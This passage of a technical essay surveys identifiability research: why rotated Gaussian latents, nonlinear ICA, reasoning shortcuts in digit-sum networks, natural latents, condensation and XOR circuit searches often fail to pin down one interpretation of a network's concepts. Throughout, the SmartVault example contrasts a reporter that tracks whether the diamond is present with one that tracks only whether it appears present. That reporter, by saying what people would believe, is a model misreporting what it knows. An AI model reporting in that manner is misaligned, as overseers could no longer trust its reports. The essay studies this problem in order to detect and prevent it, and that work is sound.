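A small example from the same paper, adapted here to a vault sensor, shows how identifiability can fail. Suppose a lamp shows green on half of all nights and red on the other half. In one model, the diamond is there on three quarters of nights, and the lamp shows green on two thirds of those nights and always shows red when the diamond is gone. In a second model, the diamond is there on half the nights and the lamp is always right. Both models make green and red equally common, so no amount of watching the lamp could distinguish them. But on a red night, the probability that the diamond is still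 there is (3/4 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/2 under the first model and 0 under the second.

Richer observations don't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose a network's activations are linear combinations of two independent latent variables, c₁ and c₂, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

d₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

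d₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so (d₁, d₂) has the same distribution as (c₁, c₂). A second model can use d₁ and d₂ as its latent variables, rotate the mixing to compensate, and produce the same activations. If c₁ is the brightness of the room and c₂ is the diamond's distance from the camera, d₁ is a difference between the two that no person would have a word for. Rotating by any other angle also works, so infinitely many models fit.

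### Independence as the only assumption

Independent component analysis is a method for recovering hidden variables on the assumption that they are statistically independent. When the mixing is linear, the rotation problem arises only with Gaussian variables. For example, if c₁ and c₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, and the new variables d₁ and d₂ are not independent, because d₂ must be 0 when d₁ is at its maximum. Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and at most one of the independent variables is Gaussian, the data determine the variables except for their order, scale and sign.

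This guarantee disappears if the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, the heights and weights of a population can be described by two independent variables, each person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. Together, these determine height and weight exactly. But each person's weight percentile and their height percentile among people of the same weight are also independent, and they explain the data just as well. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) used a construction of this kind to show that nonlinear independent component analysis has infinitely many solutions if nothing else restricts the mixing.

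Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result about methods that try to split images into independent factors such as colour, size and position. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets produce the same images, with each new factor mixing all the old ones. Ordinary training might still find the natural factors, so they tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

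### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Squires and Ravikumar's framework shows what an extra assumption has to do. Let τ be a function that replaces the latent variables with new ones. It gives a rival model only if the new variables still satisfy the assumptions about Q, and the mixing that compensates for the change still satisfies the assumptions about K. Call the functions that pass these tests T(Q) and T(K), and let H be the set of harmless changes. Under some technical conditions, the class is identifiable if every function in both sets is harmless:

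T(Q) ∩ T(K) ⊆ H

In the Gaussian example, linear mixing allows every invertible linear function. Requiring the variables to be independent with unit variance narrows these to rotations and reflections, most of which are not harmless. Excluding Gaussian variables leaves only the harmless ones in T(Q).

Sparsity can have the same effect. Suppose each observation combines at most s concepts from a long list, and each concept contributes a fixed direction in the space of activations. If s is 1, the data lie on separate lines through the origin, and these lines show the directions. For larger s, a classical condition is that any 2s of the directions are linearly independent. Two different combinations of s concepts then can't give the same activations, because their difference would be a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Squires and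 Ravikumar recover the known result that, under this condition, the concepts are unique up to order and scale if the data cover all possible combinations.

This result is relevant to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a learned dictionary. The usual version doesn't impose the condition on directions, so it lacks the guarantee, and its features can differ between training runs. Researchers could check whether a trained dictionary meets the condition, but a direct check means testing every set of 2s directions, or about 10²³ sets for 1,000 directions and s = 5.

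An auxiliary label, such as the time of day, can also exclude the rotated variables. Suppose brightness and distance both have variance 1 at night, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 by day. At night the rotated variables d₁ and d₂ are still independent. By day their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so a model that requires independence at both times excludes them. An intervention can exclude them too. Turning up the lights and changing nothing else changes only c₁ in the original model, but both d₁ and d₂ in the rotated one.

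Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use several environments, meaning data sets collected under different conditions. They treat a concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value for a latent state z is the dot product a · z. For the concept "red", one might start with a general collection of images and then select those whose redness, measured with some random error, equals b. If q is the distribution of the error, Bayes' theorem gives:

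(density of z in the selected set) / (density of z in the general set) ∝ q(b − a · z)

The right-hand side depends on no property of the image except redness. The ratio is the same whether it is computed for latent states or for images, so the images carry information about redness even if nobody knows how the latent variables produce them. Rajendran and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, n basic concepts need only n + 2 environments. Ten concepts would need 12, even in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions, where most earlier guarantees required about 1,000 environments.

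However, selecting the environments requires some access to the concept. If people sorted the SmartVault's footage by hand, the recovered direction could represent whether the diamond is there or only whether it appears to be.

### Digits known only through their sums

Often people don't record the hidden variables but know a rule that connects them to something they do record. In neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network turns the input into concepts, a fixed logical rule of this kind turns the concepts into a label, and training usually checks only the label. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, a failure in which the system gets the labels right with the wrong concepts.

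An example from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) is small enough to solve by hand. A network sees pairs of images of handwritten digits and has to assign each image a value from 0 to 9. It processes each image separately, and training reveals only the sum of the two values. For the even digits, the training data contain four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

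Let t be the value that the network assigns to images of a 6. The sums then force it to assign 6 − t to a 0, 10 − t to a 4, 2 + t to an 8 and 8 − t to a 2. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if t is between 1 and 6, so six assignments fit:

| Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
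| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The paper counts seven solutions, but solving the equations gives six. Only the top row is right, but every row predicts all four sums, and even a million more images of the same pairs wouldn't rule out the other five. The bottom row works because each training sum pairs a digit below 5 with a digit above 5, so adding 5 to the smaller digit and subtracting 5 from the larger doesn't change the total.

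New data help only if they rule out some of the rows. The sum 0 + 8 = 8 is true in every row, so adding it to the training set would rule out none. The sum 6 + 8 = 14 is true only in the top row, so adding it would rule out all the others. Labelling a single digit would also leave only one row, because any one of the five values determines t. The full task has four more sums for the odd digits. These also allow six assignments, so there are 36 in total, and labels for 4 and 9 are enough to reduce them to one.

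A network that has learned the bottom row would answer 4 for 6 + 8, but testing it on its training sums would not reveal this. Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a driving system learns from the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The system can confuse the two and still stop whenever it should. If someone then installs it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows driving through red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

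The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the rule. If training reveals only whether the sum of two digits is even or odd, the network can assign every digit any of the five values with the same parity, or assign every digit any of the five with the opposite parity. That makes 2 × 5¹⁰ assignments, nearly 20 million, even if every pair of digits appears in training. Some concepts in a task can be identifiable while others are not. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) gives an example with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, which fix the values of 0 and 1 but not those of 2, 3 and 4.

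Besides changing the rule or the data, developers can change the training objective or restrict what the network can learn. For example, they can require the network to redraw each image from the value it assigned. Four of the five wrong rows give the same value to two different digits, so a network that had learned one of those rows couldn't redraw both digits. The bottom row gives every digit its own value, so this requirement doesn't rule it out. Marconato and colleagues also report a theorem showing that if no wrong assignment fits and the rule meets a technical condition, any network that predicts the labels perfectly has learned the right concepts.

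Some researchers skip these precautions and work out what each learned concept means after training, by comparing it with a few labelled examples. This works for the bottom row, where one can rename 5 as 0, 7 as 2 and so on. It can't work for the second row, because the network gives both 4 and 6 the value 5, so no single new name for that value is right for both. Matching after training therefore helps only when the learned concepts correspond one-to-one to the real ones, and training may not favour solutions of that kind. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) reports that models trained on the even-or-odd task tend to merge digits, which suggests a bias towards simple solutions.

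When labels for concepts are scarce, developers can train several networks and compare them. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that rewards the networks for learning different concepts while still predicting the labels. In the driving example, the networks should agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, because the rule doesn't distinguish those two. If the networks disagree about a concept, the data haven't determined it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data have, since all the networks may share the same bias.

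### What equal predictions imply about language models

Digit networks have a layer that people designed to hold concepts. A language model has no such layer, but its predictions still constrain its internal states. The model reads a text x and gives a probability to each token y, a word or part of a word, that could come next. In the usual design, the last layer computes a vector f(x) for the text, and each token has its own vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). For any fixed token y₀, this gives:

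log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length M, makes exactly the same predictions. The left-hand side is then the same for both models. Choose M tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. This gives M linear equations, and solving them for f(x) gives

f(x) = A f′(x)

with the same matrix A for every text. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this result under a diversity condition, which requires the model's vectors to span the whole space. The condition is easy to meet for a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far shorter vectors.

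So if a weighted sum of one model's activations shows whether a text is in English, some weighted sum of the second model's activations does too. But A can be a rotation, so the ambiguity from the Gaussian example remains. The theorem doesn't single out any direction in the space as the one that stands for English.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models with vectors of different lengths and dropped the diversity condition. Models that make the same predictions then match, up to a linear change, only in the part of the vector that affects the predictions. The rest of the vector can differ completely. The paper also examined linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can compute a model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" from its vector for the text alone. If such a property depends only on the part that affects predictions,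 either all models that make the same predictions have it or none do.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has this form and meets the diversity condition. By the equations above, if two inputs lead to the same forecast, their final vectors must be equal. A perfectly hidden theft and a quiet night lead to the same forecast, so the final vector can't distinguish them. If the predictor represents the theft at all, it must do so in earlier layers, which these theorems don't cover. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

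Exactly equal predictions are also unrealistic. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues point out that two trained models would be sure to agree exactly if both matched the true distribution of text, but that models of this form cannot match it, because they give every sequence some probability and some sequences never occur. Nielsen and colleagues therefore studied models whose predictions are only nearly equal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and proved that it can be arbitrarily small while the models' internal vectors remain very different.

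Their construction starts with a model whose text vectors form clusters, one around each token vector. A second model rearranges the clusters and moves the token vectors with them, so each text is still closest to the right token but has different neighbours. If the token vectors are long, both models assign almost all probability to the right token, and the rearrangement affects only tokens with almost no probability. In a simulation, increasing the token vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between the two models' vectors, which would be 1 if a linear transformation related them, never rose above about 0.001.

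Something similar happened in networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one network, the truck cluster lay between the car and ship clusters, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. The researchers had also limited the vectors to two dimensions, so each cluster could have only a few neighbours.

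Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences among unlikely tokens also count. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector and a dissimilarity of 1 means the vectors are unrelated. This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for vectors with 2 entries and 0.0005 for vectors with 1,000. The two photograph networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

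One of their experiments bears on whether larger networks are harder to translate. They trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane. Wider networks made predictions closer to one another's on the stricter measure, and their internal vectors were more alike. The representation a larger network learns might therefore depend less on chance. But the task was tiny, and networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people.

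### Finding the name of a recovered variable

The assumptions behind these theorems are hard to check in a trained model. Independence is doubtful for most human concepts. For example, thefts and dark nights tend to occur together. Sparsity requires a limit on how many concepts are active at once, and nobody knows this limit for a real predictor. A good fit to the activations doesn't show that the assumptions hold, because a model that violates them may fit equally well.

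Even if the assumptions hold, the recovered variables have no names. Suppose a method extracts 1,000 yes-or-no variables from a predictor, all correct up to their order, and one of them is whether the diamond is in the vault. If the variables often differ in value, we can find that one quickly with labelled cases. About ten well-chosen cases would be enough if each ruled out half the remaining candidates. But if another variable is whether a viewer would believe that the diamond is there, labels can't separate the two, just as they can't separate the two reporters.

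This is still progress, because researchers would have two specific variables to study instead of an unlimited number of functions. They could test, for instance, which of the two changes when somebody alters the camera. But this works only if the predictor has a variable for the diamond, and an ontology mismatch could mean that it has none.

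## Statistical theory: when one model's concept must appear in another's

Every model that makes the same predictions might have to contain certain concepts in some form, however much the models' ontologies otherwise differ. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for such concepts, whose existence would limit the indeterminacy that Quine described.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two sensors or the states of two regions of space. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values, but they explain the observables with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses. If Alice is a person asking about the diamond and Bob is the predictor,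 this function is the mapping that a direct translator needs.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable M mediates between the observables if they are independent once M is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. The first batch helps to predict the second only because it gives information about the bias, so someone who already knew the bias could not use the first batch to improve their prediction of the second.

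A latent variable R is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, the colour of the frame is roughly redundant because any small patch of the frame shows it.

A variable can have one property without the other. A complete record of both observables mediates between them, but it isn't redundant, because neither observable determines it alone. A constant is redundant, but it mediates only if the observables are independent. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk barely helps us predict the state of a distant one.

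The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends the theory from probabilities to the lengths of computer programs. It compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only route between the observables. If the same information is at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe, so we can also read it there.

The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions do. Let H(R | X) be the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains after learning X. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the information that the observables still share once M is known. Then:

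H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of the bound using standard inequalities. The uncertainty about R that remains after learning M has two parts, one that X₁ would remove and one that it wouldn't. The part that X₁ wouldn't remove is at most H(R | X₁). The other part is the information that R and X₁ share beyond M. It can exceed the information that X₁ and X₂ share beyond M by at most H(R | X₂), which is small because X₂ nearly determines R. If H(R | X₁), H(R | X₂) and the information that X₁ and X₂ share beyond M are all zero, M determines R exactly.

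### The guarantee in both directions

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent variable mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's redundant one. If Bob's is also natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent variable is a mediator and is a function of every mediator Bob could choose, it must be natural. Bob could choose Λᴮ = X₁, which is a mediator because X₁ has no variation left for X₂ to depend on once X₁ is known. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant and, since it is also a mediator, natural. Without further assumptions about Bob, natural latents are the only concepts guaranteed to be translatable.

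The proof also shows that the guarantee requires little of Bob. Someone who has only recorded the state of every molecule in one chunk of gas counts as having the concept of temperature, because the temperature can be calculated from the record. The theorem therefore shows that a mapping exists, but not that the predictor has a convenient variable for the concept. The mapping might have to do all the computation needed to form the concept.

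Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity calculated from X₁ always equals one calculated from X₂, and the observables are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, and how we divide the data affects the quality of the approximation. For 1,000 rolls of a die, the error bound is much tighter if we treat the rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

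### What a small error can hide

To show how the errors work, Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is heads if more than half the flips are heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, since the first batch determines it and the second usually has the same median. The average uncertainty about the first batch's median after seeing only the second batch is about 0.058 bits. This error appears twice in the general theorem's bound, so the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. Counting each batch's error separately, as in the inequality above, reduces the bound to about 0.058 bits.

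Nearly all this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is in doubt for about 6 per cent of possible coins. The uncertainty is close to a full bit for those coins and close to zero for the rest. An average of 0.058 bits can therefore mean almost complete ignorance about a few cases.

Such an average is a poor measure of safety for the vault. Suppose thieves take the diamond on 100 nights out of 1,000. Sensor 1 is always right, but in a tenth of thefts the thief fakes sensor 2 so that it shows the diamond in place. Let T be whether there was a theft. T mediates exactly between the sensors, and sensor 1 determines it. Sensor 2 shows the diamond in place on 910 nights, and on 10 of those it has gone. The redundancy error for sensor 2 is:

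H(T | X₂) = 0.91 × [(1/91) × log₂ 91 + (90/91) × log₂ (91/90)] ≈ 0.08 bits

Without any sensor, the uncertainty about T would be 0.47 bits, so T is a fairly good approximate natural latent. But the whole error comes from the 10 hidden thefts. Bob is allowed to use sensor 2's reading as a latent variable. The best translation from that reading into "the diamond is gone" is right on 990 nights and wrong on the 10 nights when people most need an answer.

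The result is worse if the thief always fakes both sensors together. The readings then always agree, and the exact natural latent is "what the sensors show". Whether the diamond is gone is no longer a natural latent, because neither sensor determines it and the two readings remain correlated on nights with a theft. The conditions now select the human simulator's concept over the direct translator's.

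The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions can fail too. Suppose a person believes that nobody can fake sensor 2, while the predictor expects fakes at the true rate. In the person's model, the sensors always agree and T is a perfect natural latent, but in the predictor's model the sensors disagree on one night in a hundred. The theorem no longer applies, although the person could examine the concept carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen observables, so people could choose ones they predict as well as the predictor does. But developers want to translate the predictor's knowledge because it predicts some things better than people can.

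Even when every condition holds, the theorem proves that a function exists without giving a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The same competing mappings still fit the labelled examples from nights that people can judge. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) proposed a way to compute natural latents from the distribution of the observables, but we can know this distribution without knowing where a network stores the result. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular human concept is a natural latent. Temperature is an unusually favourable case, and many concepts people care about, such as health, may not be natural latents over any convenient pair of observables.

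### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of Wentworth's earlier natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) divides the hypothesis into the claims that many different minds and machines learn similar concepts, and that these concepts summarize information present in many places. For example, we can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but we can't infer one atom's motion from a distant patch. Most such details get lost in noise before they affect anything far away, so different minds have little reason to keep track of them.

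Jenner and colleagues thought the hypothesis plausible but found less mathematical support for it than its advocates sometimes implied. No theorem showed that learning systems would come to use natural abstractions. The theorems also defined only the total redundant information, without dividing it into separate concepts. For example, a gear's temperature and speed are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two.

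This second gap remains in the 2025 theorem. If temperature and speed together form a natural latent, so do their sum and difference, because each pair determines the other. The rotated variables in the Gaussian example have the same kind of ambiguity. The theorem could therefore guarantee that two models contain the same information about a gear without showing that either has a separate variable for its temperature.

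Jenner and colleagues also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles a message in a way that is reversible in principle but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so information theory treats the uncertainty about the original as zero. Wentworth agreed that this was a serious gap. The 2025 results still use entropy, so the function they guarantee might take far too long to compute. That limits their value for ontology identification, where several counterexamples to penalties on reporters depend on direct translation being slow or complex.

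A further objection is that whether a fact is redundant depends on the choice of observables. Suppose two particles are either both near position +2 or both near −2. If the observables are the two positions, each shows which side the particles are on, so this fact is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance is near zero on either side, so only the centre of mass shows which side they are on, and the fact is no longer redundant.

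Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strong reason to divide the world into nearby regions rather than into variables that combine distant places. Jenner and colleagues doubted that this rules out ordinary descriptions such as the centre of mass. Locality seems a reasonable guide for gases and gears, but it is less clear how it would apply to a network's internal activations, or to concepts such as ownership that have no particular location.

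The 2025 theorem makes more progress on an objection about infinite limits. Wentworth's earlier telephone theorem described the information that survives along an infinitely long chain of variables. But a theory of useful concepts has to cover finite distances, because some information, such as the speed of a gear, matters only nearby. The new theorem needs only two observables and gives explicit bounds on the error.

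Extending these bounds has been harder than Wentworth expected. No finite number of rolls determines a die's exact bias, so an older definition of redundancy requires only that each batch give nearly the same information about the bias as all the rolls together. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) was meant to help convert latent variables of this kind into ones that the observables determine. It claimed that redrawing such a variable using a single observable increases the redundancy error at most ninefold. Two other researchers disproved this in October 2025. A new proof later that month used a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and showed that each new error is at most five times the sum of the original ones. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem that a mediator determines a redundant variable, because that theorem doesn't depend on this step.

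### Condensation

The main rival theory, which Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, is an attempt to divide shared information into separate concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it by analogy to an information desk whose clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. To keep the total amount of text fetched low for every possible set of questions, the notebooks should hold shared information only once and be tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

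In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, the questions are observables and the amount of text is entropy. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog". The topic has 1 bit of entropy, and each word adds 1 bit once the topic is known.

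Storing the words separately takes 2 bits each, so a question about the first two words uses 4 bits. Together they contain only 3 bits of information, but separate storage counts the topic twice. Storing the topic once, under all three words, reduces the total to 3 bits. Storing it under only the second and third words means the entry for the first word has to include the topic again, which brings the total back to 4 bits. The score therefore depends on both the concepts and which observations they are about.

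A condensation is perfect if the information it uses to answer any set of questions equals the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same observables and any set of those observables, everything the first files under that set and the larger sets containing it determines everything the second files under those same sets, and vice versa. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. A natural latent corresponds to a condensation with one variable filed under all the observables and the remaining details filed under each observable separately.

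Condensation can distinguish a concept about the whole vault from one about a single corner of it, but it combines any latent variables that contribute to the same set of observables. For example, if every patch of a gear reveals both the gear's temperature and its speed, the theory treats temperature and speed as one variable. Similarly, it couldn't separate "the diamond is there" from "the diamond appears to be there" if both contributed to the same observables.

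Demski adds that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't count the clerk's effort in working out an answer from the notebooks. The objection about one-way permutations therefore applies here too. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski says that condensation and natural latents both assume the agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Both theories aim to show that the agents must then share more abstract concepts.

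Eisenstat (2026) discusses looser agreement in *Research directions in condensation*. Under strong conditions, the latent variables of two nearly perfect condensations should match one to one. But if the variables don't have to be well separated, each variable in one model is determined by a small set of variables in the other.

A random walk, in which a particle moves one step left or right at each moment, shows why a looser match may be unavoidable. One person might describe the walk by the particle's position halfway through, then by its positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide it at slightly different times. Both descriptions satisfy the independence requirements exactly, because given the particle's position at some moment, its earlier path doesn't help to predict its later one. The first person's halfway position may not match any of the second person's variables,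 though a few of them together determine it fairly well. Eisenstat doesn't know whether a better correspondence is possible. If a predictor's concepts were related to ours in this way, a correct translator would have to combine several of the predictor's variables for each human concept, and a search for a single "diamond" variable would fail.

### Trials on trained networks

Few people have tested either theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the research area has one to ten full-time researchers. Jenner and colleagues complained in 2023 that major experiments were missing, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

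Kirchner made an early attempt to apply the condensation score to language models. In the main trials, Kirchner gave the models short sequences of words and extracted candidate concepts from their activations with sparse autoencoders and two simpler methods, principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which activations vary most) and random directions. Kirchner then converted each concept into a yes-or-no variable and assigned it to the word positions it correlated with.

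In artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder's score was 86 per cent of the way to that of the true concepts. It also did best on the openings of simple children's stories, with both a small network and GPT-2 small. One of its features responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is nearly the whole sequence.

Principal component analysis performed best on a task where the model had to detect that the first of several words had appeared again. The shared concept was which of 50 possible words came first. The autoencoder used its few features for single words, such as "the first word is gym", while principal component analysis divided the 50 words into broad groups, which captured more information. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suggests that word position may be the wrong observable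 for ordinary text, which is a practical version of the two-particle problem.

These trials show that the score can rank methods sensibly, but they don't test whether good representations agree. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best-scoring concepts match as the theorem predicts.

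## Experiments on small networks: counting the mappings that fit

Theorems about identifiability rest on assumptions that are hard to check in a trained network. If the network is small enough, researchers can instead try every possible explanation of what it does and count how many meet the usual standards of interpretability research. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions, and found that those standards almost never left only one explanation.

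One of these functions is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. A full explanation of a network that computes XOR would specify which algorithm the network uses and which neurons hold intermediate results such as "both on".

### How researchers test an explanation

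Some researchers first look for the part of the network that computes its answers. A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, they delete everything else and run what remains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network give different answers, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

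Méloux and colleagues then interpreted the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and a cutoff that translates its activations into 0s and 1s. Such a mapping is consistent if translating one layer's activations and then applying the next layer's gates gives the same result as running the next layer and then translating its activations. For example, if two neurons translate to 1 and 0, and a neuron in the next layer is assigned the "and" of those two, its activation must fall on the 0 side of its cutoff.

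Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its variables. Their usual test is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often swapping internal states between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They choose a base input b, a source input s and a variable V. They run the algorithm on s, note the value of V, and run the algorithm on b with V forced to that value. They do the same with the network, copying the activations of the neurons that the mapping assigns to V. With n possible inputs:

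IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which the algorithm and the network give the same output) / n²

XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Suppose V is "both on", only A is on in the base, and both inputs are on in the source. Before the swap, the algorithm's output is "true". After the swap, "at least one on" and "both on" are both true, so the output is "false". The network passes on this pair if its output also becomes "false". If it passes on 12 of the 16 pairs, the IIA is 0.75.

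This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping matches interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm that have the same effects.

Interventions can provide evidence that labelled answers don't. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond whenever the diamond is there or somebody has faked the camera feed. In the base case, the diamond is there and the feed is faked. In the source case, a thief has taken the diamond and the feed is real. If some neurons represent whether the diamond is there, copying their state from the source case into the base case should leave the forecast unchanged, because the fake feed still shows a diamond. If they represent whether a diamond appears on the screen, the copying should remove the diamond from the forecast. Nobody has to label a hidden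 theft to make this comparison, although somebody has to know that the feed in the base case is fake.

### Tens of thousands of explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also searched the network for neurons that could hold the variables of two different XOR algorithms. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm and excluding those that were only narrower versions of others. The tests therefore could not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

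A second XOR network in the paper shows how these explanations differ. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of the circuits had 24 interpretations. In twelve of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both on" and another computes "neither on", and in the other twelve the two neurons swap roles. Both assignments work because each neuron's activation falls as more inputs turn on, so a low cutoff separates "both on" from the other cases and a high cutoff separates "neither on" from the rest.

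Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network. Four of them had perfect mappings, twelve in all, but these mappings are similar. The four formulas form two pairs, and those in each pair describe the same calculation with some labels reversed, such as "at least one on" for "neither on". All twelve mappings assign "both on" or its opposite to the same neuron. They differ in which of several duplicate neurons they use for the other variables, and in whether they include a redundant check.

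For ontology identification, rival mappings are a problem only if they give different answers to a human question. If someone asks whether both inputs are on, every consistent interpretation with a variable for "both on" gives the right answer for all four inputs, whichever neuron it uses. The interpretations disagree about how the network computes XOR, which would matter to someone who wanted to repair or edit the network. The researchers also know the truth about every possible input, so the experiment has nothing like a hidden theft. The large counts are therefore strong evidence that the tests don't single out one explanation, but only weak evidence that human concepts have rival translations.

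### The effect of width and of extra tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with two hidden layers, increasing the width of those layers from 2 to 5 neurons. The median number of explanations rose steeply, whether they started from circuits or from algorithms:

| Starting point | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, then interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
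| Algorithms, then mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true numbers of interpretations are higher because the researchers only had time to test circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

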